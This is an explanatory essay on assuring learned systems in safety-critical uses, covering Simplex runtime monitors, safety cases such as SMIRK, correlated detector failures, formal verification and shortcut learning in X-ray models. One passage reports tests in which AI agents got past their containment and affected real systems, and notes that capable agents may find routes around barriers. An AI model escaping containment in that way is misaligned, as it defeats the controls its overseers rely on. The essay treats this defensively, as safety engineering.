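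A small difference shows that the model behaves smoothly between two examples, but not that it is right. If both examples are mislabeled, the model can pass the check and be wrong everywhere between them. The check also suits distances and speeds better than photographs. Halfway between a picture of a person on the left and one of a person on the right is a double exposure with two faint people, which a camera would hardly ever record. Dietterich warns that the available methods for finding the maximum may not scale, a problem that formal proofs about networks share. He also warns that no single validation method is enough to ensure safety.

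### A simple controller that can take over

Because testing will miss some faults, engineers add a *runtime monitor*, a separate component that checks the system during use and triggers a safe action when the system crosses a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case in which the unreliable controller was a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system called Auto GCAS predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, without needing to identify why the pilot had stopped flying the aircraft.

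Engineers apply the same idea to learned controllers in the *Simplex* design, which *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally controls the system. A monitor switches control to a simple, trusted backup before the system reaches a state in which the backup could no longer keep it safe. The backup does not have to do the network's whole job. A lorry's backup, for example, only has to stop the lorry. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, because the learned controller proposes actions but the monitor determines whether they take effect.

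The difficult part is deciding when to switch. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, but no controller can save it. A car at speed v that can brake at a rate a needs v²/(2a) to stop, so the backup can prevent a collision only while the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

d ≥ v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch to braking at about 27 metres. The calculation doesn't depend on which network drives the car, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the safety proof.

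The proof depends on the braking rate, however. If rain halves that rate, the car needs 50 metres to stop, and a monitor set for dry roads would let it hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the engineers' model of it. Engineers can assume the worst braking the domain allows, but the car will then brake unnecessarily early on dry roads.

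Unnecessary interventions can make a system less safe if they lead people to turn it off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots turn it off. The designers therefore ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". They had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to decide how late the system should act. They counted a recovery as nuisance-free if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

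Later designs relax some of the original restrictions. In traditional Simplex, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) instead retrains the neural controller after it proposes an unsafe action, then returns control to it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof that the backup is safe with checks during operation, so even the backup can be a neural network.

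### Unfamiliar inputs in a safety argument

The braking rule needs the distance to the obstacle. If a learned vision model supplies that distance and misses the obstacle, the monitor will calculate that the road is clear. Engineers therefore also want monitors that detect when the vision model has received an unfamiliar input.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a detector of European traffic signs to show that an input can be unfamiliar for different reasons. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain, so the safety argument doesn't cover it and the system needs a fallback. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may include too few pictures of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that the data covered, in which case it needs better training. Their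 review finds uses for out-of-distribution detection throughout a system's life.

| Stage | What out-of-distribution detection contributes |
|---|---|
| Specification | A measurable requirement, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a stated detection rate |
| Data collection | Evidence of gaps between the data and the domain |
| Training and verification | Regions where the model is unreliable, which may need more data or a narrower domain |
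| Use | A trigger for a fallback or, if inputs drift over time, for retraining and a revised safety argument |

A detector built into the model takes less computing than a separate one, but its performance depends closely on the model's, so it gives less independent evidence.

Neither kind of detector identifies danger directly. A robot trained in buildings with white ceilings may work well under black ones, in which case a detector that stops it there has raised a false alarm. Familiar inputs can also be dangerous if the engineers specified the wrong behaviour for them. Hodge and colleagues criticise studies that treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety.

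### A safety case for an emergency brake

Engineers bring such evidence together in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), a method from the University of York, provides a process and standard argument patterns for learned components. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each of the last five ends with its own argument, and these arguments together form the component's safety case.

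Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, used the method on SMIRK, an emergency brake for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. They limited its domain to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a car travelling at up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't a pedestrian ("ghost braking"). Missing a pedestrian is more likely to kill, but the driver can still brake, whereas a driver has no chance to counteract ghost braking, which can also be fatal.

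The team set numerical limits for these hazards. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, the vision model may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. It may produce no more than one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres. For the data, the team generated simulated images and checked that they covered a range of distances, positions and types of pedestrian.

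On the internal test images, the model missed only about 0.3% of pedestrians within 50 metres. But it made 444 false detections within 80 metres across 105,588 images, about four times the limit. To reduce these, the team added an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs images poorly when they differ from its training data, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an image is unfamiliar. When the system rejected such images, false detections fell to 13, while missed pedestrians rose from 173 to 193. The hazard analysis supports accepting this trade-off because the miss rate stayed far below its limit and the driver can do nothing about ghost braking.

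The team also planned tests of the whole braking system. Six features of the pedestrian and the car, such as walking speed and crossing angle, gave 2,430 combinations. The team reduced these to 25 scenarios that together include every pair of values at least once. This is efficient if failures come from one or two conditions, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine. Another 13 scenarios used objects for which the car should not brake.

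The results show how a safety case can expose a specific weakness and lead engineers to fix it. They are weaker evidence of how the system would handle unfamiliar objects on a real road, because the test objects were simple shapes, such as cones and spheres, that the team had listed in advance. Borg and colleagues warn that simulated data particularly limit the value of such negative examples. The method required 34 separate pieces of documentation and evidence even for one pedestrian on an empty road.

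A team that wants its product approved may also overlook objections to its own argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) addresses this with "argument defeaters", which are explicit reasons a claim in the safety case might be false. Outside reviewers can add more, and the engineers then have to answer each one or weaken the claim.

### Two detectors with a shared weakness

When one detector misses too much, an engineer can add another. Suppose the lorry has two detectors that each miss 1 stopped vehicle in 1,000, and it brakes if either one sees the vehicle. If their misses are independent, both miss

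1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

of the vehicles, which is ten times better than the limit of 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as thick fog that blinds both. The shared cause makes both fail in 1 case in 10,000, and the other misses coincide only by chance:

1/10,000 + (9/10,000)² ≈ 1/10,000

The pair now misses about a hundred times as many vehicles as the first calculation suggested and ten times as many as the limit allows. A third detector with the same weakness would hardly help, because it would also miss vehicles in fog. For the pair to miss no more than about 2 vehicles in a million, shared causes would have to account for no more than about one miss in a thousand.

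Components trained on the same data are likely to share causes of failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model often failed together. They advise engineers not to multiply the reliabilities of such agents without evidence that the failures are independent. Safety engineers usually respond by combining components that work in different ways. For example, a radar does not depend on the pictures used to train a camera's vision model, so a type of vehicle missing from those pictures can still produce an echo. Engineers still have to look for causes of failure that affect both, such as a shared power supply.

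The benefit also depends on how the components are connected. SMIRK brakes only if the radar detects an object, the camera model identifies a pedestrian and the detection passes later checks, including one that rejects pedestrians detected in mid-air. This arrangement reduces ghost braking, but a miss at any step prevents the car from braking. If the radar and the camera model each independently missed 1 pedestrian in 1,000, the car would fail to brake for about 2 in 1,000. An extra check can therefore make a system more dangerous if engineers misjudge which error is worse.

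### Conditions that nobody listed

The process depends on a description of the domain, and critics can reasonably doubt that anyone could write a complete one for a city street. The National Academies accept that many systems will meet new kinds of object even inside their domain. A system may also fail to notice that it has left the domain. For example, if a car's domain excludes fog but the car relies on learned vision to recognise it, the car will sometimes miss the fog and keep driving.

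Engineers can test a novelty detector on unusual objects held back from training, but the National Academies acknowledge that nobody can check before deployment whether those objects are representative of the ones the system will encounter. The system approach therefore still has the problem that undermined the statistical guarantees for individual models.

One reply is to narrow the domain until people can describe it, as Borg and colleagues did. This suits a fenced-off warehouse better than a taxi service. Another is to act cautiously when the model is unsure. The National Academies suggest that a car should slow down and move closer when it cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, and should keep well away from a new kind of object that looks able to move. This can work even if the car never identifies the object correctly, as long as it detects that something is there.

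Dietterich replies that the design should be treated as permanently unfinished. The people who run the system should count anomalies and near misses, which can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone. Some near misses, such as extremely hard braking, are easy to record, but others leave no obvious trace. Suppose a car must stay two metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian jumps out of its way. The car's log shows that it kept its distance, although it would have broken the rule if the pedestrian had stood still. Dietterich thinks causal models could identify such cases, but says AI still lacks methods for detecting them.

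When a new hazard appears, engineers collect data on it, retrain the model and verify the system again. Dietterich wants them to keep the design process "on standby", and lists budget cuts and staff reductions among the disturbances that can push a system towards danger. Because redesign only protects people who meet the hazard later, the first people to meet it have only the fallbacks that engineers had already built.

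### Systems without a defined domain

A general-purpose chatbot may be asked about taxes and then about a drug dose. Dietterich notes that such systems have no defined operational design domain outside narrow applications, and that frequent changes in the technology alter what they do and what harm they can cause. Without a defined domain, engineers have no list of scenarios from which to derive hazards or tolerable error rates.

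Pan and colleagues reply by defining a domain for each deployed product rather than for the underlying model. They ask engineers to state the intended users, inputs and tools, and what counts as a failure. For an agent that can act, they advise specifying its work as carefully as a junior operator's, but limiting its authority "as if it were an untrusted service account". Every external action passes through a separate gate that the agent cannot alter. Fixed rules block clearly forbidden actions, and another monitor looks for sequences of ordinary actions that do not fit the task. Responses can range from extra logging to isolating the whole system.

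This resembles Simplex, with permissions in place of the laws of motion. But no formula can determine whether medical advice will harm its reader, as one can for a car's stopping distance. Gates are therefore better suited to actions with clear limits, such as making payments or deleting files, than to advice. A safe fallback is also harder to find for advice, because refusing to answer can harm someone who urgently needs help.

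The evidence for such a system also goes out of date quickly. Pan and colleagues argue that any change to the model, a prompt or a tool requires retesting every part it affects. They also cite cybersecurity tests in which agents got past their containment or affected real systems while the usual safeguards were reduced or switched off. They treat these as failures of the surrounding system as well as of the agent, and recommend blocking network access by default, listing the permitted targets and installing a kill switch. Such barriers work only if engineers have closed every route around them, and a more capable agent may find routes the engineers missed.

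## The view that learned models should not yet hold life-critical roles

Safety systems built around a model protect people mainly from hazards that engineers foresaw. Some critics conclude that learned models should not yet make life-critical decisions, at least without close human supervision. The best known is Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre and has advised the US road safety regulator. She doubts that today's models can cope with unexpected situations. Another group would accept AI in such roles if its developers first gave a quantitative guarantee, ideally a mathematical proof, that the risk is low enough.

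### Probability and judgement

Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, distinguishes two ways people understand a scene. They build a picture from what their senses detect (bottom-up reasoning) and fill the gaps from experience (top-down reasoning). For example, a driver who sees a lane marking half covered by snow can infer where the rest of it runs. Cummings argues that vision models reason only bottom-up, so they can fail when a branch hides part of a road sign. Engineers usually respond by collecting more pictures of partly hidden signs, but each new condition then needs its own data.

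Cummings ranks tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. From least to most uncertain, they require skill (keeping in lane), rules (stopping at a stop sign), knowledge (recognising a half-hidden sign) and expertise (choosing what to do when several signs conflict). Learned models do well at the first two levels, which make up most of driving, so a car can drive well for a long time before it meets a case it cannot handle. In Las Vegas in 2017, a lorry driver backed slowly towards a driverless shuttle, expecting it to make room. The shuttle had no rule for this and could not reverse, and the two collided.

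In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), an essay for IEEE Spectrum, Cummings argues that estimating probabilities is not the same as judgement under uncertainty. She describes a robotaxi run by Cruise that began a left turn across traffic in June 2022. It predicted that an oncoming car would turn, although that car was going too fast to do so. The robotaxi braked in the middle of the junction and the oncoming car hit it, injuring people in both cars.

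Better probabilities might have let this car weigh the consequences of each action, as Chow's rule does for abstention, but such a rule only weighs the possibilities that the system represents. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of another Cruise car, which braked but ran her over. The car then failed to detect that she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet as it moved to the kerb. Better estimates of the usual possibilities would not have helped if they did not include a person under the car.

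Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, sorts crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 into four groups.

| Cause | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
| Possible false detection: the car brakes for something that is not there and is hit from behind | 50% |
| Mistake after an unexpected action by someone else | 33% |
| Missed detection | 10% |
| Bad plan based on a correct view of the scene | 7% |

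Cummings says that designers had anticipated only the last two groups, which make up 17% of the crashes. This supports her claim that failures are hard to predict, but the 50% figure is uncertain. A car hit from behind may have braked for a good reason, and in a 2025 paper Cummings put false detections at only twice the number of missed ones, which would make false detections about 20% of crashes. A high share of crashes from behind also does not mean a high rate. If human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 30 of them from behind, and driverless cars have 40 over the same distance, 20 of them from behind, then driverless cars have a higher share of crashes from behind but fewer of them.

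The claim that models lack top-down reasoning has also weakened since 2021. In Li and colleagues' tests, the best vision model far outperformed people on pictures partly covered by unrelated patches, although other models failed badly. Cummings's more practical objection remains, which is that nobody can predict which cases a given model will get wrong.

### What Cummings would permit

Cummings does not want to ban driverless cars, and in the IEEE Spectrum essay she calls it irresponsible to demand a ban or even a pause on AI. On The Deep View podcast, she asked only that driverless cars be "slightly better than your average human driver". She is much stricter about generative AI, which produces text, images or plans. Her *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025) proposes a moratorium on its use in weapons and in any other system that could injure or kill. The moratorium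 would last until researchers can reliably predict hallucinations and developers have access to real-world test facilities. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she also rejected putting language models inside nuclear reactors.

| Use | Cummings's position |
|---|---|
| Blind-spot warnings and automatic emergency braking | Every car should have them |
| Sorting scans for radiologists, or minor cockpit tasks | Acceptable as help for a person |
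| Slow shuttles in protected places and low-speed city taxis | Acceptable, though imperfect |
| Replacing people in safety-critical work | Not without significant human oversight |
| Generative AI in any safety-critical system | Not until its errors are predictable and proper test sites exist |

Some of the evidence for the moratorium is out of date. Cummings cites studies in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, made successful plans in only about 12% of attempts and struggled with mathematics. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But the case for the moratorium depends on whether a model's mistakes can be predicted, and a model that solves harder problems can still make mistakes that nobody predicts.

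Cummings also acknowledges that a system kept off public roads may never become safe enough to use on them, since developers learned how common false braking was only by putting cars on those roads. She proposes building physical test ranges where systems can face difficult conditions without endangering the public. Such ranges would catch some failures earlier, but staff can stage only the conditions they think of, and developers had not expected false braking.

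### Asking for a guarantee first

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, start from the standards for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to show that an AI system is safe, and that tests alone cannot show this. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A driverless car's good record may also stop being a reliable indication of its future safety if people begin to drive more aggressively around it.

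Their comparison is with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures helped to bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. They want AI to have a similar basis, made of three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what its designers are unsure of.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable and how much risk society will tolerate.
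- A *verifier* produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Take a learned controller for an insulin pump. The world model could be a set of equations for how food and insulin change a patient's blood sugar, with a range of values for how strongly different patients respond. The specification could say that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar must be at most one in a million per day. The verifier would then have to show that

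P(blood sugar falls too low on a given day) ≤ 1/1,000,000

for every patient and every meal that the world model allows. This differs from a test on 10,000 patients because it covers every case in the stated range, including those that nobody tried.

Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees, such as an estimated upper limit on risk that becomes more exact with more computing power. They say engineers should assume distribution shift will happen, so they want the world model to include all relevant future effects and to err on the side of caution. The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, likewise wants performance guarantees for machine learning in safety-critical fields, and says general-purpose models cannot yet meet them.

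### Proofs about small networks

A trained network is a fixed formula. (Chatbots give varying answers largely because the software around the network picks words partly at random.) It is therefore possible to prove statements about it of the form

for every input x in the set X, the output f(x) is in the set Y

Suppose a tiny network sets a car's braking force b, from 0 to 1, using the distance d to an obstacle in metres:

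b = max(0, 50 − d)/50 − max(0, 10 − d)/10

Engineers want the braking force b to be at least 0.4 whenever the distance d to the obstacle is 30 metres or less. They test it at 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 metres, and it passes every time. A proof has to cover every distance up to 30 metres. Each "max" in the formula is either on or zero, and within each combination the formula is a straight line, so checking the ends of the line is enough. From 10 to 30 metres the second max is zero and b equals 1 − d/50, which has a lowest value of 0.4. Below 10 metres both are on and b equals 0.08d, so the braking force drops below 0.4 at less than 5 metres and reaches zero at the obstacle. The tests missed this fault because none of them was closer than 5 metres.

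Real networks have too many combinations of "on" and "off" units to list. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that considers a unit's "on" and "off" cases separately only when it has to. They tried it on 45 networks developed for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units and about 10⁹⁰ combinations. One property they checked was that a network would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Reluplex proved several properties, found inputs that violated others, and ran out of time on some.

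Verification programs have since improved a great deal. An annual competition for them, VNN-COMP, has included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. Large language models can be more than a thousand times larger still. Size alone is also a poor measure of progress, because the programs usually check only narrow properties of large networks, typically whether a classifier's answer for a particular photograph stays the same if each pixel changes very slightly.

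### Describing snow to a verifier

ACAS Xu suits this method because its inputs are a few measured quantities, so a condition such as "the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away" is already mathematical. If the input is a photograph, a condition such as "it is snowing" must first be defined in terms of pixels. The verifier would need the set of all pixel values that could show a snowy road with a pedestrian on it. Writing down that set would require an exact definition of how pedestrians appear in images, which would largely remove the need for a learned model to find them.

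The usual substitute is a limit on how much each pixel can change. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and engineers have proved that a model that reads scans gives the same answer when no pixel changes by more than 0.01. A new hospital's scanner makes every pixel brighter by 0.1, so the proof does not cover its scans. Widening the limit to 0.1 would include them, but it would also include scans in which some pixels become lighter and others darker in the shape of a faint tumour. Even a perfect model would not satisfy the wider property, because its answer should change when a tumour appears.

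Engineers can describe brightness with a single number and prove that a network's output stays stable as that number changes. Snow changes a scene in many more ways, because it hides markings, blurs edges and alters how people dress and walk. A new hospital can differ in its patients and record-keeping as well as its scanners. Engineers could train a generative model to produce snowy pictures and verify the network on every picture that model can produce, but the proof would depend on how accurately this second learned model represents snow.

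### A proof applies to the model of the world

This problem is central to the criticism of guaranteed safety. Dickson (2024) points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, engineers would struggle to get models and starting data accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about the real world. If the insulin patient starts a drug that increases their response to insulin beyond what the world model allows, they are in danger even though the proof is still valid.

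In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says some proposals would need the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He favours using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work. A developer who offered only verified tools would also lose out to competitors with generally capable AI.

Supporters can reply that a wide enough world model allows for some ignorance. If nobody knows exactly how strongly a patient responds to insulin, the proof can cover a range of responses well beyond anything doctors have seen. This works for a few quantities with known limits, though it makes doses more cautious. It does not help with an effect that the equations leave out.

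Another reply is that AI will make proofs much easier to produce, and recent progress supports this. AI systems now write long proofs that a small, trusted program can check, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them. This removes much of the labour that kept formal methods out of ordinary engineering, and should make it far more practical to prove conventional code correct, including the code of runtime monitors. The gain for large networks is less certain, because a statement about a large network may be false, or may be true but have no short proof.

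Making proofs easier to produce does little to ensure that the specification is right. If an insulin pump's specification requires only that blood sugar not fall too low, a pump that never delivers insulin satisfies it. An AI system could prove this in moments, but the patient could die of high blood sugar. The checking program confirms that the proof establishes the specification as written, but only people who understand diabetes can judge whether the specification is right. AI can help them by drafting specifications and searching for loopholes. That may be enough to make proof a reasonable condition of approval for pumps and aircraft advisories, where experts can list the relevant quantities. Strictly requiring proof for systems that interpret photographs or free text would in practice ban them.

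### The cost of waiting

Banning or delaying learned models can also cause deaths. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) reports 39,254 road deaths in the United States in 2024 and an estimated 36,640 in 2025, and treats the human driver as "the control group". If a driverless car kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do, keeping it off the road until it is perfect means accepting more deaths. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) argues that driverless cars could save tens of thousands of lives a year, and that people's inflated opinion of their own driving is slowing adoption.

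The benefit depends on how much driving the cars do. If they halved the death rate and did a tenth of all driving, they would save about 1,800 lives a year at the 2025 level of road deaths. Cars with an 80% lower death rate would have to do about two thirds of all driving to save 20,000 lives a year, which is a long way off.

A short delay now can still lead to many deaths. Suppose the cars would save 100 lives in their first year, 1,000 in the second and 10,000 in the third. If they start a year late, they will save 1,100 lives over those three years instead of 11,100. The delay would mean 10,000 more deaths, even though the cars would have saved only 100 lives in their first year.

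The calculation assumes that the cars are safer and that deploying them early does not slow their later adoption, and both assumptions can fail. Cummings warns that serious incidents could turn the public against the technology. Cars that run the same software also share its faults. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, had to recall its whole fleet because its cars kept driving round stopped school buses. Nobody was hurt, but a deadly shared fault could undo years of lower average risk before engineers corrected it.

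The argument is strongest against a demand for proof, because operating data could show that a car is safer than human drivers even if nobody can prove anything about its network. It is weaker against Cummings, who asks for little more than human-level safety and mainly disputes whether companies have shown it. Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but Cummings stresses that remote staff still help its cars.

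Conner (2026), in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, accepts that driverless cars could save lives but rejects human driving as the safety standard. Commercial aviation kills almost no passengers, and Conner attributes the difference to what leaders decide is safe enough. Applying aviation's standard immediately could keep out cars that are safer than the drivers they would replace. Regulators could avoid this by admitting cars that are clearly safer than human drivers and tightening the standard as the technology improves, provided they can withdraw a fleet when a shared fault appears.

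## Does a good test score predict performance in the field?

People deciding whether a model is safe to deploy have to predict its performance mostly from test scores. People who favour broad training data have the most reason to trust those scores. In the experiments on ImageNet, models that did better on ordinary images nearly always did better on unfamiliar ones. If that were true everywhere, developers could make models more dependable just by raising their test scores.

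But a score that predicts which model will do best may not predict how well it will do. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the old scores predicted the ranking well but overstated accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points. A hospital that buys a model needs to know how often the model will be wrong, and gains little from knowing that the alternatives would have been worse.

### Models that tie in testing

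Many parameter settings of a large network fit the training data about equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it could return many different models with equally good scores on held-out data. These models may rely on different features, and neither the training nor the held-out test favours the ones whose features will still work elsewhere.

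The problem can arise with only two parameters. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D per day, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Data from the first weeks determine only this difference. A disease with β = 0.8 and D = 2 grows at 0.3 per day, and so does one with β = 0.35 and D = 20. In the standard epidemic model, 8% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and 58% at the peak of the second, and a program that fits the early data perfectly could predict either.

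D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the random numbers that start the training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures barely predicted its accuracy on distorted ones. Two copies disagreed about 51% of the time on photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, compared with 25% on ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. Broader training data reduced the disagreement but did not remove it. Copies of a larger model, pretrained on a much bigger collection of images, disagreed 25% of the time on the unusual photographs and 9% on the ImageNet pictures.

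Medical models behaved similarly. Ten copies of a model that finds diabetic eye disease performed about equally well on images from familiar cameras, but their performance varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data. In another test, the researchers built 1,000 genetic scores to predict pressure inside the eye, using different but nearly interchangeable genetic markers. How well a score worked for British people was only weakly related to how well it worked for others (the rank correlation was 0.135).

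In failures of the cow-and-camel kind, the training data favour a misleading feature, but here some of the tied models may already be good enough. Engineers can look for them with *stress tests*, which directly check a required behaviour, such as accuracy on images from a new camera. Choosing a model this way lowers ordinary accuracy little, if at all, but it only works for behaviours that someone thinks to test.

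### When the better model does worse

Later studies found cases where choosing the model with the best test score is worse than choosing at random among good models. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) describes five patterns that can appear when researchers plot many models' ordinary accuracy against their accuracy under shift.

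| Pattern across models | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Both accuracies rise together | The shift is mild |
| Equal ordinary accuracy, widely varying accuracy under shift | Underspecification |
| Every model does badly under shift | The shift is too severe for the learned features to work |
| No clear trend | Underspecification in a task that is also hard to learn |
| Accuracy under shift falls as ordinary accuracy rises | Training rewards features that mislead after the shift |

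An earlier large study had found the first four patterns but never the last. Teney and colleagues found it in Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals used for detecting tumours. They retrained the last layer of each of ten networks many times, for one to ten passes through the data. They also trained thousands of versions that had to rely on different features from one another. Accuracy at the new hospital rose with ordinary accuracy up to a point, then fell as ordinary accuracy kept rising.

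Teney and colleagues could also explain why others had missed the falling pattern. It disappeared when they plotted only the models trained for exactly ten passes and put all ten networks on one graph. The pattern also appeared, to some extent, in four of the five other datasets they tried. In these cases, the usual practice of stopping training when ordinary accuracy peaks would discard the models that work best elsewhere.

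Methods designed to remove shortcuts also have this problem, because engineers still have to choose the methods' settings. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that scores on the data used to choose settings substantially overestimated the corrected models' final test scores. In one version of the CelebA hair-colour task, choosing by those scores also led to the wrong setting. The smallest groups contained so few pictures that each picture considerably affected the choice.

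Even when models with higher test accuracy are also more accurate in the field, a model with higher average accuracy can be worse for some groups of patients. Suppose a new model makes three more errors per 100 patients than the old one among 700 of a hospital's patients, and 20 fewer per 100 among the other 300. It makes 39 fewer errors in total, so its average accuracy is higher, but it is less accurate for the group that makes up 70% of patients.

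Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched existing benchmarks for groups of test cases on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse. They trained several hundred to several thousand models for each dataset and recorded which test cases each model got right. They then used an algorithm to search for the largest such group, and checked the result on models not used in the search.

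In the chest X-ray test, models trained on four collections were tested on detecting abnormalities in X-rays from a fifth. Across all 71,433 X-rays in the fifth collection, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 (77%), it was −0.60. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest or disease of the lining around the lungs. The effect varied greatly between datasets. In a set of sketches of everyday objects and animals, the algorithm used to find subsets with a negative correlation selected only 250 images, 6% of the total.

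In Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, concludes that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This is possible but not typical, since a correlation of −0.60 allows many exceptions and the algorithm was designed to find the most unfavourable cases. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and the full datasets, so a high score remains a reasonable guide for an average patient. The algorithm also needs the correct answers for the new hospital's patients, so nobody could use it to find the badly served group before collecting those answers.

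### Hospitals hidden in X-rays

Medical researchers had already encountered this problem in practice. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a model on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays combined, then tested it on new patients.

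| Test patients | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH mixed | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

People often cite the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 as a failure to work at a new hospital. The two middle rows suggest that the mixed test was at fault. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the NIH. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using anything visible in the lungs, scored 0.861 on the mixed test. Networks trained to identify the hospital did so for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two sources. Within a single hospital this shortcut is useless, and there the model did no better than it did in Indiana. (The Indiana score is uncertain, because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia.)

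Zech and colleagues then created the shortcut on purpose. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall rate of pneumonia. When the rate at one hospital was about ten times the rate at the other, the model scored higher on the mixed test but not on the Indiana test. When the rates were equal, it did about equally well on both. Adding a second hospital had both widened the range of patients and introduced the shortcut, which complicates the case for broad data.

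Models built to detect COVID-19 from X-rays were a more extreme case. Many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model with 408 images of COVID-19, mostly from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 NIH images of people without it. The model lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

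DeGrave and colleagues found that the model was using the position of the patient's shoulders and the small letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray. To check this, they swapped the letters between an infected and an uninfected patient's images. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the letters, and by more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size. Performance at the new hospitals was no better with simpler networks or with a model trained on the Spanish images, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same region.

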